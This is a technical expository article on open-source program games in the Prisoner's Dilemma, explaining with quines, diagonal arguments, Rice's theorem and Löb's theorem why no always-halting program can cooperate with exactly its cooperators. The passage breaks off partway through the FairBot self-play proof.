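# Why no program can cooperate with exactly the programs that cooperate with it

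## Programs that read each other's source code, and the rule of matching cooperation with cooperation

In game theory, a program game (or open-source game) is a game in which each player submits a computer program instead of choosing a move, and each program receives the other's source code before it acts. Economists and computer scientists have studied such games since the 1980s, largely because they make cooperation possible where ordinary players would have no reason to cooperate. A program can base its move on how the other program works, so a computer can carry out the instruction "I will cooperate if you will." The most general form of this instruction would be a program that cooperates with exactly those programs that cooperate with it. No program that always finishes running can do this, for reasons that come from the theory of computation and have little to do with the game's payoffs.

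### The game and its payoffs

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D) without seeing the other's choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles of this kind at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker supplied the name and the story about two prisoners. The payoffs here are from *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022). The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

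| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Row defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 for cooperating and 4 for defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Row does better by defecting either way, and the same holds for Column. If both players follow this reasoning, each gets 1, though each would have gotten 3 if both had cooperated. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing their own choice alone.

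In the program game, each player submits a program that chooses the action for them. X(Y) is the action, C or D, that program X returns when it receives the source code of program Y. If the players submit X and Y, the first plays X(Y), the second plays Y(X), and the table gives the payoffs. The programs run once and the game ends, so there are no earlier moves to reward or punish.

A program equilibrium is a pair of programs in Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player could have earned more by submitting a different program. Tennenholtz (2004) named the concept in *Program Equilibrium*, building on an observation he credits to John von Neumann, that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. Ken Binmore had earlier suggested studying players with their code numbers written on their foreheads, and Howard (1988) took up the suggestion in *Cooperation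 in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. Just before his paper went to press, Howard discovered that Preston McAfee had reached the same main result in an unpublished 1984 paper. Oesterheld also lists Ariel Rubinstein's 1998 book *Modeling Bounded Rationality* among the origins of the idea.

### Three simple programs

CooperateBot always returns C and DefectBot always returns D, whatever their input. CliqueBot cooperates if the opponent's source code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. These three names come from *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014). McAfee, Howard, Rubinstein and Tennenholtz all arrived at CliqueBot, which Howard called MIRROR.

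Two copies of CliqueBot cooperate, and each owner gets 3. If one owner switches to any other program, the remaining CliqueBot reads a text different from its own and defects, so the switcher gets 1 at best. Neither owner gains by switching, so the pair is a program equilibrium, with mutual cooperation in a game played only once. Howard made the same point with an imaginary tournament among five copies of DefectBot and five of MIRROR, each playing every other entrant once. With his payoffs of 2 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, each DefectBot scores 9 and each MIRROR 13. With the payoffs in the table above, the scores would be 9 and 17.

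Tennenholtz went further and showed that this kind of text comparison can support many outcomes. A player can always secure at least 1 by defecting. Some program equilibrium yields any pair of payoffs that gives each player at least 1 and that the two could reach by choosing their actions, with or without randomizing. Both players submit the same program, which carries out the agreed behaviour against a copy of itself and defects against any other text. The agreed payoffs can be unequal. If the first player always cooperates and the second cooperates with probability one half, the expected payoffs are 1.5 and 3.5, and two copies of a suitable program can enforce this agreement. Two copies of DefectBot are also an equilibrium, with a payoff of 1 each.

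So cooperation in equilibrium is easy to get. But an equilibrium only concerns the two programs that the players submit, and CliqueBot's equilibrium requires both players to have settled on the same text. CliqueBot defects against every other program, even CooperateBot and programs that differ from it only in ways no human reader would care about.

### How a program can know its own text

To compare the opponent's code with its own, CliqueBot needs its own code. Many authors simply assume that the game hands each program a copy of itself. The assumption is harmless, because a program can rebuild its own text without help. At first sight this looks impossible: a program that contained its full text in quotation marks would have to be longer than itself. The way out is to store only part of the text and to use the stored part twice. Programs that reproduce their own source code in this way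 are called quines. Here is CliqueBot as a quine, on one line:

```
t = "t = @; me = fill(t); if opponent = me: C, else: D"; me = fill(t); if opponent = me: C, else: D
```

The operation `fill(t)` replaces the sign @ in the text t with t itself, in quotation marks. The stored text begins "t = @", so the result begins with "t = ", followed by the whole stored text in quotation marks and then the remaining instructions. This result matches the program above character for character, so the variable `me` now holds the program's complete source code, which an ordinary comparison can check against the other program's. Howard gave a version in plain English and another in the programming language BASIC.

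The trick works no matter what the program does with its own text. Kleene's recursion theorem, a basic result in the theory of computation, states the general fact. For any computable procedure f that takes two texts, there is a program e such that, for every text y, running e on y gives the same result as running f on e and y. This means that if we write a procedure that refers to "my own source code", there is a program that behaves as the procedure describes. Every program in the later argument that mentions itself relies on this theorem.

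### One changed comment

Programmers often leave comments in their code, remarks for human readers that the computer skips. If a programmer adds the comment "version 2" to CliqueBot, the result depends on where the comment goes.

If the game gives each program its own text, or if the programmer adds the comment to both the instructions and the stored text, the result is a second CliqueBot. Each version recognizes only its own exact copies, so when the two meet, both defect and each owner gets 1. Howard noticed that a few extra spaces are enough to cause this. He remarked that populations that cooperate within a type but not across types, because of minute differences, are "scarcely unknown in the real world". Barasz and colleagues compared a world of such programs to an all-out war between incompatible cliques.

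If the programmer instead adds the comment to the end of the quine without updating the stored text, the altered program still rebuilds the old text, without the comment. It therefore cooperates with the original CliqueBot, whose source matches that text. The original defects because the altered program's source includes the comment, so the altered program gets 0. The altered program also defects against its own copies, since they do not match the text it rebuilds.

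Barasz and colleagues consider the obvious patch, a list of approved programs with which to cooperate, and warn that the list would have to include only programs that cooperate back. That condition is hard to meet because adding the list changes the program's own text. Suppose the owner of the original CliqueBot lists the second CliqueBot, the one with the comment in both places. The second CliqueBot accepts only its own copies, so it still defects, while the original now cooperates with it and gets a payoff of 0 instead of 1. Programs that accept each other by text have to be written with each other in mind. Howard pointed out that one can do this for a pair of programs, so that each recognizes the other and neither recognizes itself. He also suggested comparing only the part of the code that handles the Prisoner's Dilemma. This would let programs that differ elsewhere cooperate, though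 the relevant part must still match exactly.

Howard called cooperating with more opponents without becoming open to exploitation "a genuine problem". *Loebian cooperation version 2*, a draft posted on the forum LessWrong, has a similar goal. It describes a program that cooperates with similar implementations of the same algorithm regardless of "irrelevant details like coding style or comments". Both goals suggest that a program should consider what its opponent does rather than how its opponent's code is written.

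### Programs that never answer

The most direct way to find out what an opponent does is to run it. Suppose a program runs the opponent's code, gives it its own source code as input, and returns the same action the opponent does. Against CooperateBot it returns C, and against DefectBot it returns D. Against a copy of itself, it runs the copy, which runs another copy, and so on forever. Neither program ever returns an action, so the payoff table doesn't assign them payoffs.

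The literature deals with programs that may never halt in two ways. One is to let players submit only total programs, which halt with an answer on every input. Tennenholtz ensures this by using a programming language without loops, in which every program halts. For richer languages, he requires that a program reach an action regardless of what the other players submit. Howard considers a fixed limit on computing time, and also the milder demand that a program "must always stop eventually". The other way is to allow every program, including the copying program, and assign a default action to any that gives no answer. Oesterheld, who allows either convention, gives defection as an example of the default. Two copies of the copying program then count as defecting against each other.

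The difference affects what a program can determine about its opponent. Under the ban, a program that runs its opponent on a given input will eventually get an answer. If silence counts as defection, an opponent can defect by running forever, and waiting can never confirm this, because the opponent might still answer at the next step.

Adding a time limit to the program guarantees that it halts. Howard sketches a program, here called the N-step copier, that runs the opponent for N steps, copies its answer if there is one, and otherwise defects. It never cooperates with a defector, because it returns C only if the opponent's simulated run has returned C. But it defects against its own copies, because running N steps of another program takes at least N steps, so neither copy returns an answer within the other's limit. It also defects against a program that counts to N + 1 and then cooperates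 with everyone. A large enough increase in N would fix this case, but the copier would still defect against slower cooperators.

### The universal conditional cooperator

What CliqueBot and the N-step copier both fall short of is a rule that mentions only actions. A universal conditional cooperator is a program U such that, for every program X,

U(X) = C if and only if X(U) = C.

"Every program" means every program allowed in the game, so under the ban X can be any total program. For now, all programs are deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same action. The rule depends only on the action X takes against U, not on X's text, its author's intentions or what X does against third parties.

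A match between U and X can end in four ways, and two of them break the rule.

| U(X) | X(U) | Payoff to U | Payoff to X | Rule | Name for X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | C | 3 | 3 | kept | |
| D | D | 1 | 1 | kept | |
| D | C | 4 | 0 | **broken** | missed cooperator |
| C | D | 0 | 4 | **broken** | exploiter |

A missed cooperator for U is an opponent that cooperates with U while U defects against it. An exploiter of U is an opponent that defects while U cooperates. Barasz and colleagues call a program unexploitable if it has no exploiters. The program that counts to N + 1 is a missed cooperator for the N-step copier. CooperateBot, which answers at once, is a missed cooperator for CliqueBot but not for a copier with a reasonable step limit.

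A program can easily avoid either error alone. DefectBot never cooperates, so no program can exploit it, but it misses every program that cooperates with it. CooperateBot misses no cooperators, but DefectBot exploits it. CliqueBot and the N-step copier cannot be exploited, but both miss some programs that cooperate with them.

Following the rule also doesn't always give U the highest score. The rule requires U to cooperate with CooperateBot for a payoff of 3, when defecting would bring 4, the best payoff in the table. Whether defecting against a program that cooperates counts as a loss therefore depends on what one wants from U. The rule also doesn't determine how U treats its own copy. With X = U, it becomes "U(U) = C if and only if U(U) = C", which is true whatever U does. A program could therefore follow the rule perfectly and still defect against itself, which its designer would surely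 not want.

Even so, the rule is demanding because it must hold against every admissible opponent, including one written specifically to break it by someone who has read U's source code. Can any total program follow the rule against all of them? If none can, must each one defect against some program that cooperates with it, or must it cooperate with some program that defects against it?

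## The opponent that contradicts any program certain to halt

No total program can follow the rule, because each one has an opponent that makes it break the rule. This opponent, called a contrarian program, takes only a few lines to write. It computes what the total program does against it and then does the opposite.

### One opponent for every total program

The general contrarian program, K, is a small change to the copying program of the previous section:

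```
K(opponent):
    me = K's own source code
    answer = run opponent on me
    if answer = C: return D
    else: return C
```

Let f be the procedure that takes two texts, e and p, runs p on e, and returns the opposite action. By Kleene's recursion theorem, there is a program K that gives the same result on any p as f gives on K's source code and p. So whenever p halts on K's source code, K returns the opposite of p's action.

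Now let U be any total program, and let U and K play each other.

1. K receives U's source code and runs U on K's source code.
2. U is total, so this run ends. Its result is U(K), the action that U also plays in the match.
3. K returns the opposite action, so K(U) = C exactly when U(K) = D.
4. The rule requires K(U) = C exactly when U(K) = C. Whichever action U(K) is, U breaks the rule.

These steps don't depend on how U works, so the same K defeats every total program. CooperateBot cooperates with K, so K defects and exploits it. DefectBot and CliqueBot both defect against K, so K cooperates with them, and each has defected against a program that cooperates with it. The N-step copier runs K for N steps, but K spends those steps simulating the copier and hasn't returned an answer by the limit, so the copier defects. K's simulation of the copier ends a little later with the result D, so K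 cooperates.

If a is U's action and b is K's, the rule requires a = b, but K's code makes b the opposite of a, so no pair of actions satisfies both. An earlier approach, by van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, looks for consistent pairs of actions when each strategy depends on the other's output. Barasz and colleagues object that there are often several such pairs, or none. A program that follows the rule has two when it plays its own copy, since both can cooperate or both can defect, and none when it plays K.

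So either U or K must fail at its task, and U always does. K can run U to the end because U is certain to halt. If U also tried to run K to the end, each would keep running the other and neither would finish. A program that is certain to halt must therefore return its action without first obtaining K's.

### K against itself

K is not a total program, because it runs forever against its own copy, as the copying program does. If it halted, K(K) would have to be the opposite of K(K), and no action is its own opposite. If players may submit only total programs, nobody can submit K, so the argument above doesn't apply to that game.

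*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) uses a slightly weaker ban. It requires the set of admissible programs to be "mutually halting", meaning that each program in the set returns an action when given any program in the set, including itself. No mutually halting set can contain K, because K doesn't halt against a copy of itself.

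If every program has to halt, no single program can do the opposite of every program it plays. Suppose a program X did. When X played itself, X(X) would have to be the opposite of X(X), which is impossible. Each program therefore needs a contrarian of its own.

### A contrarian that ignores its opponent

For a given total program U, the bespoke contrarian K_U contains U's complete code and always runs that:

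```
K_U(opponent):
    me = K_U's own source code
    answer = run U on me
    if answer = C: return D
    else: return C
```

K_U never uses its opponent's source code. This makes a stronger result possible:

For every total program U, there is a total program K_U that returns the same action to every opponent, and that action is the opposite of U(K_U).

The proof has four lines.

1. Let f be the procedure that takes two texts, e and y, runs U on e, and returns the opposite action. By the recursion theorem, there is a program K_U such that, for every y, K_U(y) is the opposite of U(K_U).
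2. Since U is total, it reaches the action U(K_U) in finite time. K_U therefore halts on every input.
3. The action U(K_U) doesn't depend on y, so K_U returns the same action to every opponent.
4. Put U in the place of y. K_U(U) is the opposite of U(K_U), so U breaks the rule against K_U.

If U defects against K_U, then K_U cooperates with everybody, so U defects against a program that behaves exactly like CooperateBot. If U cooperates with K_U, then K_U defects against everybody, so U cooperates with a program that behaves exactly like DefectBot. Every total program therefore either defects against some unconditional cooperator or cooperates with some unconditional defector.

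An unexploitable total program must therefore defect against at least one program that cooperates with everybody. If a designer instead makes a total program cooperate with every program that cooperates with it, it must also cooperate with at least one program that defects against everybody.

The result is surprising partly because the opponent is simple. K looks like a trick because its action depends on what the other program does, but K_U always takes the same action. Such programs are standard entrants in these games, and Duclaux and colleagues require every set of admissible programs to include one that always cooperates and one that always defects. U may well treat those two correctly, cooperating with CooperateBot and defecting against DefectBot as the N-step copier does, and still fail against K_U, which behaves like one of them but has a different text.

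The result holds because K_U exists, even if nobody submits it, since the rule covers every admissible program. To write K_U, a player would need to know U's code in advance, and players normally choose their programs without knowing what the other will submit.

### A worked example

Suppose a designer reasons that a program can't defect unless its code tells it to return D. The designer writes a program, here called Scanner, that looks for this instruction:

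```
Scanner(opponent):
    if opponent contains "return D": return D
    else: return C
```

Scanner is total, because searching a finite text always ends. Its bespoke contrarian includes a copy of it:

```
K_Scanner(opponent):
    define Scanner(text):
        if text contains "return D": return D
        else: return C
    me = K_Scanner's own source code
    if Scanner(me) = C: return D
    else: return C
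```

When the two programs meet, the match goes as follows.

1. Scanner searches K_Scanner's text, finds "return D", and defects.
2. K_Scanner rebuilds its own text and runs its copy of Scanner on it.
3. The copy searches the same text, finds the same phrase, and returns D.
4. The test in K_Scanner's second-to-last line fails, so K_Scanner goes to the last line and cooperates.

Scanner gets 4 and K_Scanner gets 0. K_Scanner contains an instruction to defect, but would reach it only if Scanner returned C on K_Scanner's text. Scanner returns D, so K_Scanner cooperates with every opponent.

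The same construction can produce the other error. Suppose the contrarian's author encodes its copy of Scanner by replacing each letter with the next one in the alphabet, so that "return D" becomes "sfuvso E". The contrarian decodes the copy before running it. The author also replaces the contrarian's last two lines with "return opposite(answer)", where "answer" is the copy's result and "opposite" exchanges C and D. This disguised contrarian doesn't contain the phrase "return D".

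| Opponent | Contains "return D" | Scanner's action | Opponent's action against everybody | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K_Scanner | yes | D | C | missed cooperator |
| Disguised K_Scanner | no | C | D | exploiter |

Both opponents run Scanner on their own text and reverse the answer, but they behave differently because Scanner returns different answers for the two texts. For an exploitable program, then, the error can depend on the contrarian's text.

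### Why this is a diagonal argument

The construction is a diagonal argument, a type of proof that goes back to Georg Cantor's work on infinite sets. The table below shows where the name comes from. Each row except the last shows what one program does against the four contrarians in their undisguised form. The last row shows what each contrarian does against every opponent.

| | K_CooperateBot | K_DefectBot | K_CliqueBot | K_Scanner |
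|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | **C** | C | C | C |
| DefectBot | D | **D** | D | D |
| CliqueBot | D | D | **D** | D |
| Scanner | D | D | D | **D** |
| Contrarian's own action | D | C | C | C |

A program follows the rule against all four contrarians only if its row matches the last row. The last row is the bold diagonal with C and D swapped, so each program's row differs from it at least in the column of that program's own contrarian. Some rows also differ in other columns. DefectBot, for example, defects against three contrarians that cooperate.

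A program can easily match the last row in all four columns, for example by storing the texts of the four contrarians and the right reply to each. But this is a fifth total program, so the table needs a fifth row and a fifth column, and the new row is wrong in the new column.

### Why exceptions don't repair a program

Suppose Scanner's designer learns about K_Scanner and adds an exception, so that the program cooperates if the opponent's text is exactly K_Scanner's and otherwise scans as before. This works against K_Scanner, because K_Scanner still contains the old Scanner and so still cooperates with everybody, and the patched program now cooperates with it.

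But K_Scanner has infinitely many variants. Adding a comment ("1", "2", "3" and so on) to both its instructions and its stored text gives a new program that still runs Scanner on its own actual text. Each variant does the opposite of what Scanner does against it. The same is true of the variants of K_U for any total U, even if U defects against some and cooperates with others. Every total program therefore breaks the rule against infinitely many opponents. The patched Scanner's exception covers only one text, so it still defects against all the commented variants of K_Scanner, and all of them cooperate with it.

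The designer could broaden the exception by removing comments before comparing texts. Nakayama, in *Kinship-Recognition and Self-Sacrifice in Prisoners' Dilemma*, used a similar method to extend CliqueBot's cooperation to more programs. He fixed a finite stock of redundant instructions, which don't affect what a program does, and considered the family of all programs made by adding them to the end of a given program. The family is infinite, but a program can still check whether a text belongs to it, because the added instructions can't be longer than the text. Nakayama's "kinship-recognizing" program cooperates with its whole family and defects against all other programs.

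The kinship-recognizing program still misses some cooperators. Nakayama showed that there is always a program outside the family that behaves identically to it. This outsider, which Nakayama calls self-sacrificing, cooperates with the kinship-recognizing program because that program cooperates with itself. The kinship-recognizing program defects in return because the outsider's text doesn't belong to the family. A different method of recognizing relatives wouldn't remove the problem, since by Rice's theorem no program can identify all the texts that produce a given behaviour.

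With the broader exception, Scanner would handle K_Scanner and all its commented variants. But the modified Scanner is a new total program with its own contrarian. The exception doesn't cover this contrarian, which contains the new code, including the exception itself. If the designer adds another exception, the resulting program will have a contrarian too.

The designer might try to deal with the whole sequence at once. Let V be a program that generates the contrarians of Scanner, the patched Scanner, the twice-patched Scanner and so on, and compares each with its opponent's text. V can still be total, because each contrarian's text contains the one before it, so the texts keep getting longer and V can stop once they are longer than its opponent's. If V finds a match, it runs that contrarian, which is certain to halt, and copies its action. V therefore replies correctly to infinitely many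 contrarians, but its own contrarian, K_V, isn't in the sequence.

A program can even recognize its own contrarian. U can rebuild its own text as CliqueBot does, insert it into the template for K_U, and check whether the result is the opponent's text. But U still has to return an action when the check succeeds. If it cooperates, K_U's copy of U also cooperates, and K_U defects. If it defects, the copy also defects, and K_U cooperates. Neither action is correct, so U fails even with full information about its opponent.

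### What the proof uses

The proof assumes no limit on U's intelligence or computing power. U may run for a billion years, simulate its opponent under every condition its designer can think of, or search an enormous number of proofs, as long as it eventually stops. Duclaux and colleagues study a program that cooperates only if it finds a proof, up to a fixed length, that its opponent cooperates. They show that it is unexploitable if the proof system proves only true statements. It also halts against every opponent, so it must defect against some program that cooperates with everybody, however high the length limit is.

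The proof also does not use payoffs, whereas Barasz and colleagues use them to show that for every program, there is some opponent against which another program does better. Given a program X, their opponent Y compares texts and cooperates with every program except X. Since Y defects against X, X gets at most 1, while another program could defect against Y and get 4. X can still keep the rule against Y by defecting, but no action would let U keep the rule against K_U.

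The proof requires U to act deterministically and to base its action only on the opponent's text. U runs once in the match and once inside K_U, and the proof depends on both runs giving the same action. They could give different actions if U tossed a coin, or if the game gave U a secret password that its copy inside K_U didn't have.

Opponents must also be able to contain and run U. K_U is longer than U and takes more time, since it has to rebuild its own text and then run U to the end. If all programs have the same limit on length or running time, and U uses all of it, K_U exceeds the limit. The rules could also exclude K_U on other grounds. *Rationality, Computability, and Nash Equilibrium* (Canning, 1992) shows that two players whose algorithms are common knowledge can act rationally if the games come from a natural class of solvable games and the opponents also use rational algorithms.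 K_U chooses its action without considering payoffs, so a restriction to rational opponents might well exclude it.

A limit on length or time may not be enough by itself, though, because some opponents can contradict U without running it. Duclaux and colleagues define a program's transpose as the program made by swapping C and D everywhere in its source code. They prove that, in their system, a program and its transpose always take opposite actions against each other. When U reads its transpose and the transpose reads U, the two computations are the same except that C and D are swapped. Every program in their system therefore breaks the rule against its own transpose, which has the same length and takes the same number of steps.

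For example, Scanner's transpose cooperates if the opponent's text contains "return C" and otherwise defects. The texts of Scanner and its transpose both contain "return C" and "return D", so when they play each other, Scanner defects and its transpose cooperates.

This shortcut works only if the programming language treats the two letters alike. For example, suppose a program cooperates if C comes before D in the alphabet and otherwise defects. Its transpose defects if D comes before C and otherwise cooperates, so both programs cooperate. K_U doesn't have this weakness, because it gets U's action by running U.

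The proof uses the remaining requirement, that U halt, only when K_U runs U on K_U's own text. If U halts there, it breaks the rule against K_U even if it runs forever against every other opponent. If U runs forever on K_U's text, K_U never gets an answer to reverse, so it also runs forever and the contradiction doesn't arise.

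## What the halting problem and Rice's theorem add, and what changes if programs may run forever

The contrarian argument works even if every program in the game halts. Rice's theorem and the unsolvability of the halting problem give another proof for the game in which programs may run forever. In that game, a program can wait for its opponent to cooperate, but no finite wait can establish that the opponent never will. If the program itself may wait forever, and never answering counts as defection, it can cooperate with exactly the programs that cooperate with it.

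### The halting problem

The halting problem is to decide, for any program M and any input w, whether M eventually stops when run on w. No total program solves it. The result goes back to Alan Turing's work of 1936, and Martin Davis named the problem in the 1950s. The usual proof takes a supposed halting tester and builds a program much like the contrarian. That program applies the tester to its own text, runs forever if the answer is "halts", and stops if the answer is "runs forever".

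A total program that followed the rule against every opponent could serve as a halting tester. For any M and w, consider this opponent:

```
X(opponent):
    run M on w
    return C
```

X ignores the program it plays against. If M halts on w, X reaches its last line and cooperates with every program. If M runs forever on w, X never returns an action, which counts as defection.

Suppose a total program U follows the rule against every program, including those that run forever. We could then find out whether M halts on w by giving U the text of X and reading U's answer. U always answers because it is total, and it returns C exactly when X cooperates with it, which happens exactly when M halts on w. This would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so no such U exists.

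For example, let M go through the even numbers above 2 in order and stop if it reaches one that is not the sum of two primes. M halts only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, so U's move in the Prisoner's Dilemma would settle the conjecture.

### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice generalized the result in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. A property of programs is semantic if it depends only on what a program computes, meaning the result it returns on each input and the inputs on which it runs forever. A semantic property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. By Rice's theorem, no total program can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program has a given non-trivial semantic property.

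Rice's theorem applies to the property "X returns C on U's source code", for any fixed program U. The property is semantic, because two programs that return the same results on all inputs either both have it or both lack it. It is non-trivial, because CooperateBot has it and DefectBot lacks it. Therefore no total program can decide it for every X. But a total U that followed the rule would decide it, by returning C on exactly the programs that have the property, so no such U exists.

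The theorem also applies if U's text is replaced with any other fixed text. For instance, no total program can decide, for every X, whether X cooperates with CliqueBot. A program therefore faces the same difficulty when it tries to work out how others treat a third program as when it tries to work out how they treat it.

### How this proof differs from the contrarian's

The reduction from the halting problem depends on opponents that never answer. If the game allows only total programs, X is allowed only when M halts on w, and then X cooperates with everybody. Even CooperateBot treats all of these opponents correctly, so the reduction proves nothing about that game. The contrarian K_U, which is built for U, always halts, so it defeats U there too.

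Rice's theorem doesn't settle the game of total programs either. What X does against U is undecidable only when X may be any program. In the total game, anyone can find out by running X on U's text, since the run is certain to end, but U still fails against K_U.

The two proofs are closely related. The reduction shows that U must fail against some opponent, but it doesn't identify one. We can construct one by choosing M to be the program from the proof that the halting problem is undecidable. This M runs U on the text of X, stops if U returns D, and runs forever if U returns C. The resulting X cooperates with everybody if U defects against it, and never returns if U cooperates with it. This X is K_U with "return D" replaced by an endless loop.

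A short proof of Rice's theorem also produces K_U. Suppose a total program decides some non-trivial semantic property. Take one program that has the property and one that lacks it. By the recursion theorem, we can write a program that applies the decider to its own text and then behaves like whichever of the two makes the decider's answer wrong. If the two programs are CooperateBot and DefectBot, and the decider is U, the new program is K_U.

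### What Rice's theorem leaves possible

Programs can still predict each other in particular cases. For any given pair, one program either cooperates with the other or doesn't, so either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" gives the right answer. Rice's theorem only rules out a single program that always halts and is right about every X.

Many individual cases are easy. The T2 Temporal Prover, a verification tool, has automatically proved that certain routines in Windows device drivers always finish, although no tool could do this for every routine. Some infinite families are manageable too. Barasz and colleagues study "modal agents", whose actions depend only on whether certain statements about their opponents are provable. They give a procedure that works out what any two modal agents do against each other, and two of the researchers wrote a program that carries it out.

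Some matches are hard to settle for reasons other than Rice's theorem. Duclaux and colleagues analysed the 78 pairings in a collection of twelve programs and established the outcomes of 69. The outcomes of the other nine depend on open questions about the lengths of proofs. All twelve programs halt against one another, so a computer could in principle settle every pairing by running them, but the runs would take impossibly long.

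Rice's theorem also doesn't cover tests of a program's text. A program can always check whether its opponent's text is identical to its own, as CliqueBot does, or contains the phrase "return D", as Scanner does. It can also check whether the opponent returns C within 1,000 steps, by running it for that long. The theorem doesn't cover this test either, because the test depends on running time as well as results. Two programs might both return C, one after 900 steps and the other after 1,100, and only the first would pass.

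Rice's theorem allows tests that err on one side only. The N-step copier, for example, misses some cooperators but never cooperates with a defector. Type checkers make a similar compromise, rejecting some programs that would have run without trouble in order to exclude a whole class of errors. By Rice's theorem, a total one-sided test must get some programs wrong, but the theorem does not determine how often actual players would submit such programs.

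### Why a program can confirm cooperation but not its absence

If X cooperates with U, running X on U's source code eventually returns C. Cooperation with U is therefore semi-decidable, which means that a program can confirm it in finite time whenever it holds.

The absence of cooperation is different, because X may defect by running forever, and then the wait never ends.

No method can fill this gap for every opponent. Suppose some procedure could always confirm, in finite time, that an opponent X never cooperates with U. We could then run X against U and run this procedure, alternating one step of each. For every X, one of the two would eventually produce an answer, so we could always decide whether X cooperates with U, which contradicts Rice's theorem.

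The rule concerns X's behaviour on a single input, U's source code, so one result is enough to establish that X cooperates with U. Cooperating with everybody is a property that isn't even semi-decidable, so no program can cooperate with exactly the opponents that have it. By the Rice–Shapiro theorem, a program can confirm a semantic property in finite time only if finitely many of the opponent's results are enough to guarantee it, and no finite number of results guarantees that an opponent cooperates with everybody.

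### Copying the opponent, with no time limit

From here on, players may submit any program, and a program that runs forever counts as defecting. X(Y) = D now means that X, given Y's source code, either returns D or runs forever.

The copying program from the first section, which runs its opponent and returns the same action, follows the rule against every opponent X, as three cases show:

- If X returns C, the copying program returns C.
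- If X returns D, the copying program returns D.
- If X runs forever, the copying program runs forever too, and both count as defecting.

The copying program doesn't contradict the theorem about total programs, because it isn't total. Contrarians don't make it fail. When it plays the general contrarian K, each program runs the other, so neither run ends and both count as defecting.

Suppose K has a time limit and cooperates if the copying program hasn't answered after a million steps. K now halts, so the copying program runs it to the end, gets the answer C, and cooperates as well. If K instead defected at the deadline, the copying program would return D. The copying program returns the same action as any opponent that halts against it, so the two can't end up taking opposite actions.

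The copying program's weakness is still that two copies of it run each other forever and so defect, which the rule permits. The same thing happens if the two programs differ only by a comment or are written in different programming languages.

The outcome also depends on how we treat a program that never answers. If never answering counted as cooperation, the copying program would still follow the rule against every program, and two copies would cooperate by running forever.

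### FairBot as an endless search

FairBot uses proofs instead of simulation. It cooperates if there is a proof that its opponent cooperates with it. The proofs are in Peano Arithmetic (PA), the standard formal theory of the natural numbers. PA's statements can also be about programs if we encode the programs' texts and computations as numbers. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) points out that PA can represent any computable function, so the opponent may be written in any programming language.

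As an endless search, FairBot looks like this:

```
FairBot(opponent):
    me = FairBot's own source code
    for each text p, shortest first:
        if p is a PA proof of "opponent returns C on me": return C
```

Checking whether a given text is a valid proof always ends, because each line must be an axiom or follow from earlier lines by a fixed rule. But the list of texts never ends, so FairBot returns C if it finds the proof it is searching for, and otherwise runs forever instead of returning D.

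Barasz and colleagues write FairBot with a line that returns D if no proof exists. A program searching through all proofs would never reach that line. They avoid the problem by treating FairBot as a formula of arithmetic instead of a running program. FairBot cooperates if the formula is true and defects if it is false. The running program takes the same actions if running forever counts as defection.

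FairBot also follows the rule against every opponent. There are two directions to prove.

1. Suppose X cooperates with FairBot, so that X returns C on FairBot's source code after some number of steps. We can write down the complete state of the computation after each step. Each state follows from the one before by fixed rules, and PA can verify this by calculation, just as it can verify that 2 + 2 = 4. Put together, these verifications are a PA proof that X returns C. FairBot eventually reaches this proof, or a shorter one, and cooperates.
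2. Suppose FairBot cooperates with X. Then it has found a PA proof that X returns C on FairBot's source code. If PA is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements, X does return C.

The argument in the first direction explains why Duclaux and colleagues call simulation and proof "two sides of the same coin". A simulation that ends is a proof of what the simulated program does, so adding one to FairBot might save time but wouldn't make FairBot cooperate with any opponent that its proof search misses.

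The second direction depends on the soundness of PA, which mathematicians generally accept. Levine (2026) notes in *Math for AI safety* that only PA's theorems about the programs' outputs need to be true.

So if programs may run forever, two very different programs satisfy the definition of a universal conditional cooperator. FairBot is the better one, because it cooperates with itself.

### Löb's theorem

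FairBot cooperates with a copy of itself because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It seems to have the same trouble with its copy as the copying program, since each FairBot cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other does. Critch and colleagues asked around 100 computer science students and faculty what would happen with a version of FairBot that limits proof length. About 95% wrongly predicted that the search would fail and the programs would defect.

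For any sentence φ of arithmetic, let □φ be the sentence "there is a PA proof of φ". PA can express □φ because proofs, like programs, can be encoded as numbers. Löb's theorem is the following:

If PA proves □φ → φ, then PA proves φ.

By Löb's theorem, PA can prove "if φ is provable, then φ" only for sentences φ that it can prove anyway, even though we accept the implication for every φ because we believe that whatever PA proves is true. If φ is a contradiction, such as 0 = 1, the implication means that PA never proves a contradiction. PA can therefore prove that it never proves a contradiction only if it does prove one. This special case is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

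The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence that refers to itself, much as a quine contains its own text. Suppose PA proves □φ → φ.

1. There is a sentence Ψ that amounts to "if PA proves this sentence, then φ". More exactly, PA proves that Ψ is equivalent to □Ψ → φ.
2. If PA proves Ψ, then PA also proves □Ψ, because it can verify the proof. From Ψ and □Ψ together, PA derives φ. This reasoning can itself be carried out in PA, so PA proves □Ψ → □φ.
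3. By assumption, PA proves □φ → φ. Together with step 2, this gives a PA proof of □Ψ → φ.
4. But □Ψ → φ is equivalent to Ψ, so PA proves Ψ.
5. Since PA proves Ψ, it also proves □Ψ, and with step 3 it proves φ.

Critch and colleagues concede that Ψ is hard to relate to the programs in the game. They conjecture that a more illuminating argument exists, in which an entire proof refers to itself, and list this as an open problem.

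### FairBot against itself

Let φ be the sentence "FairBot returns C on FairBot's source code".

1. When FairBot plays its own copy, the sentence it tries to prove is φ.
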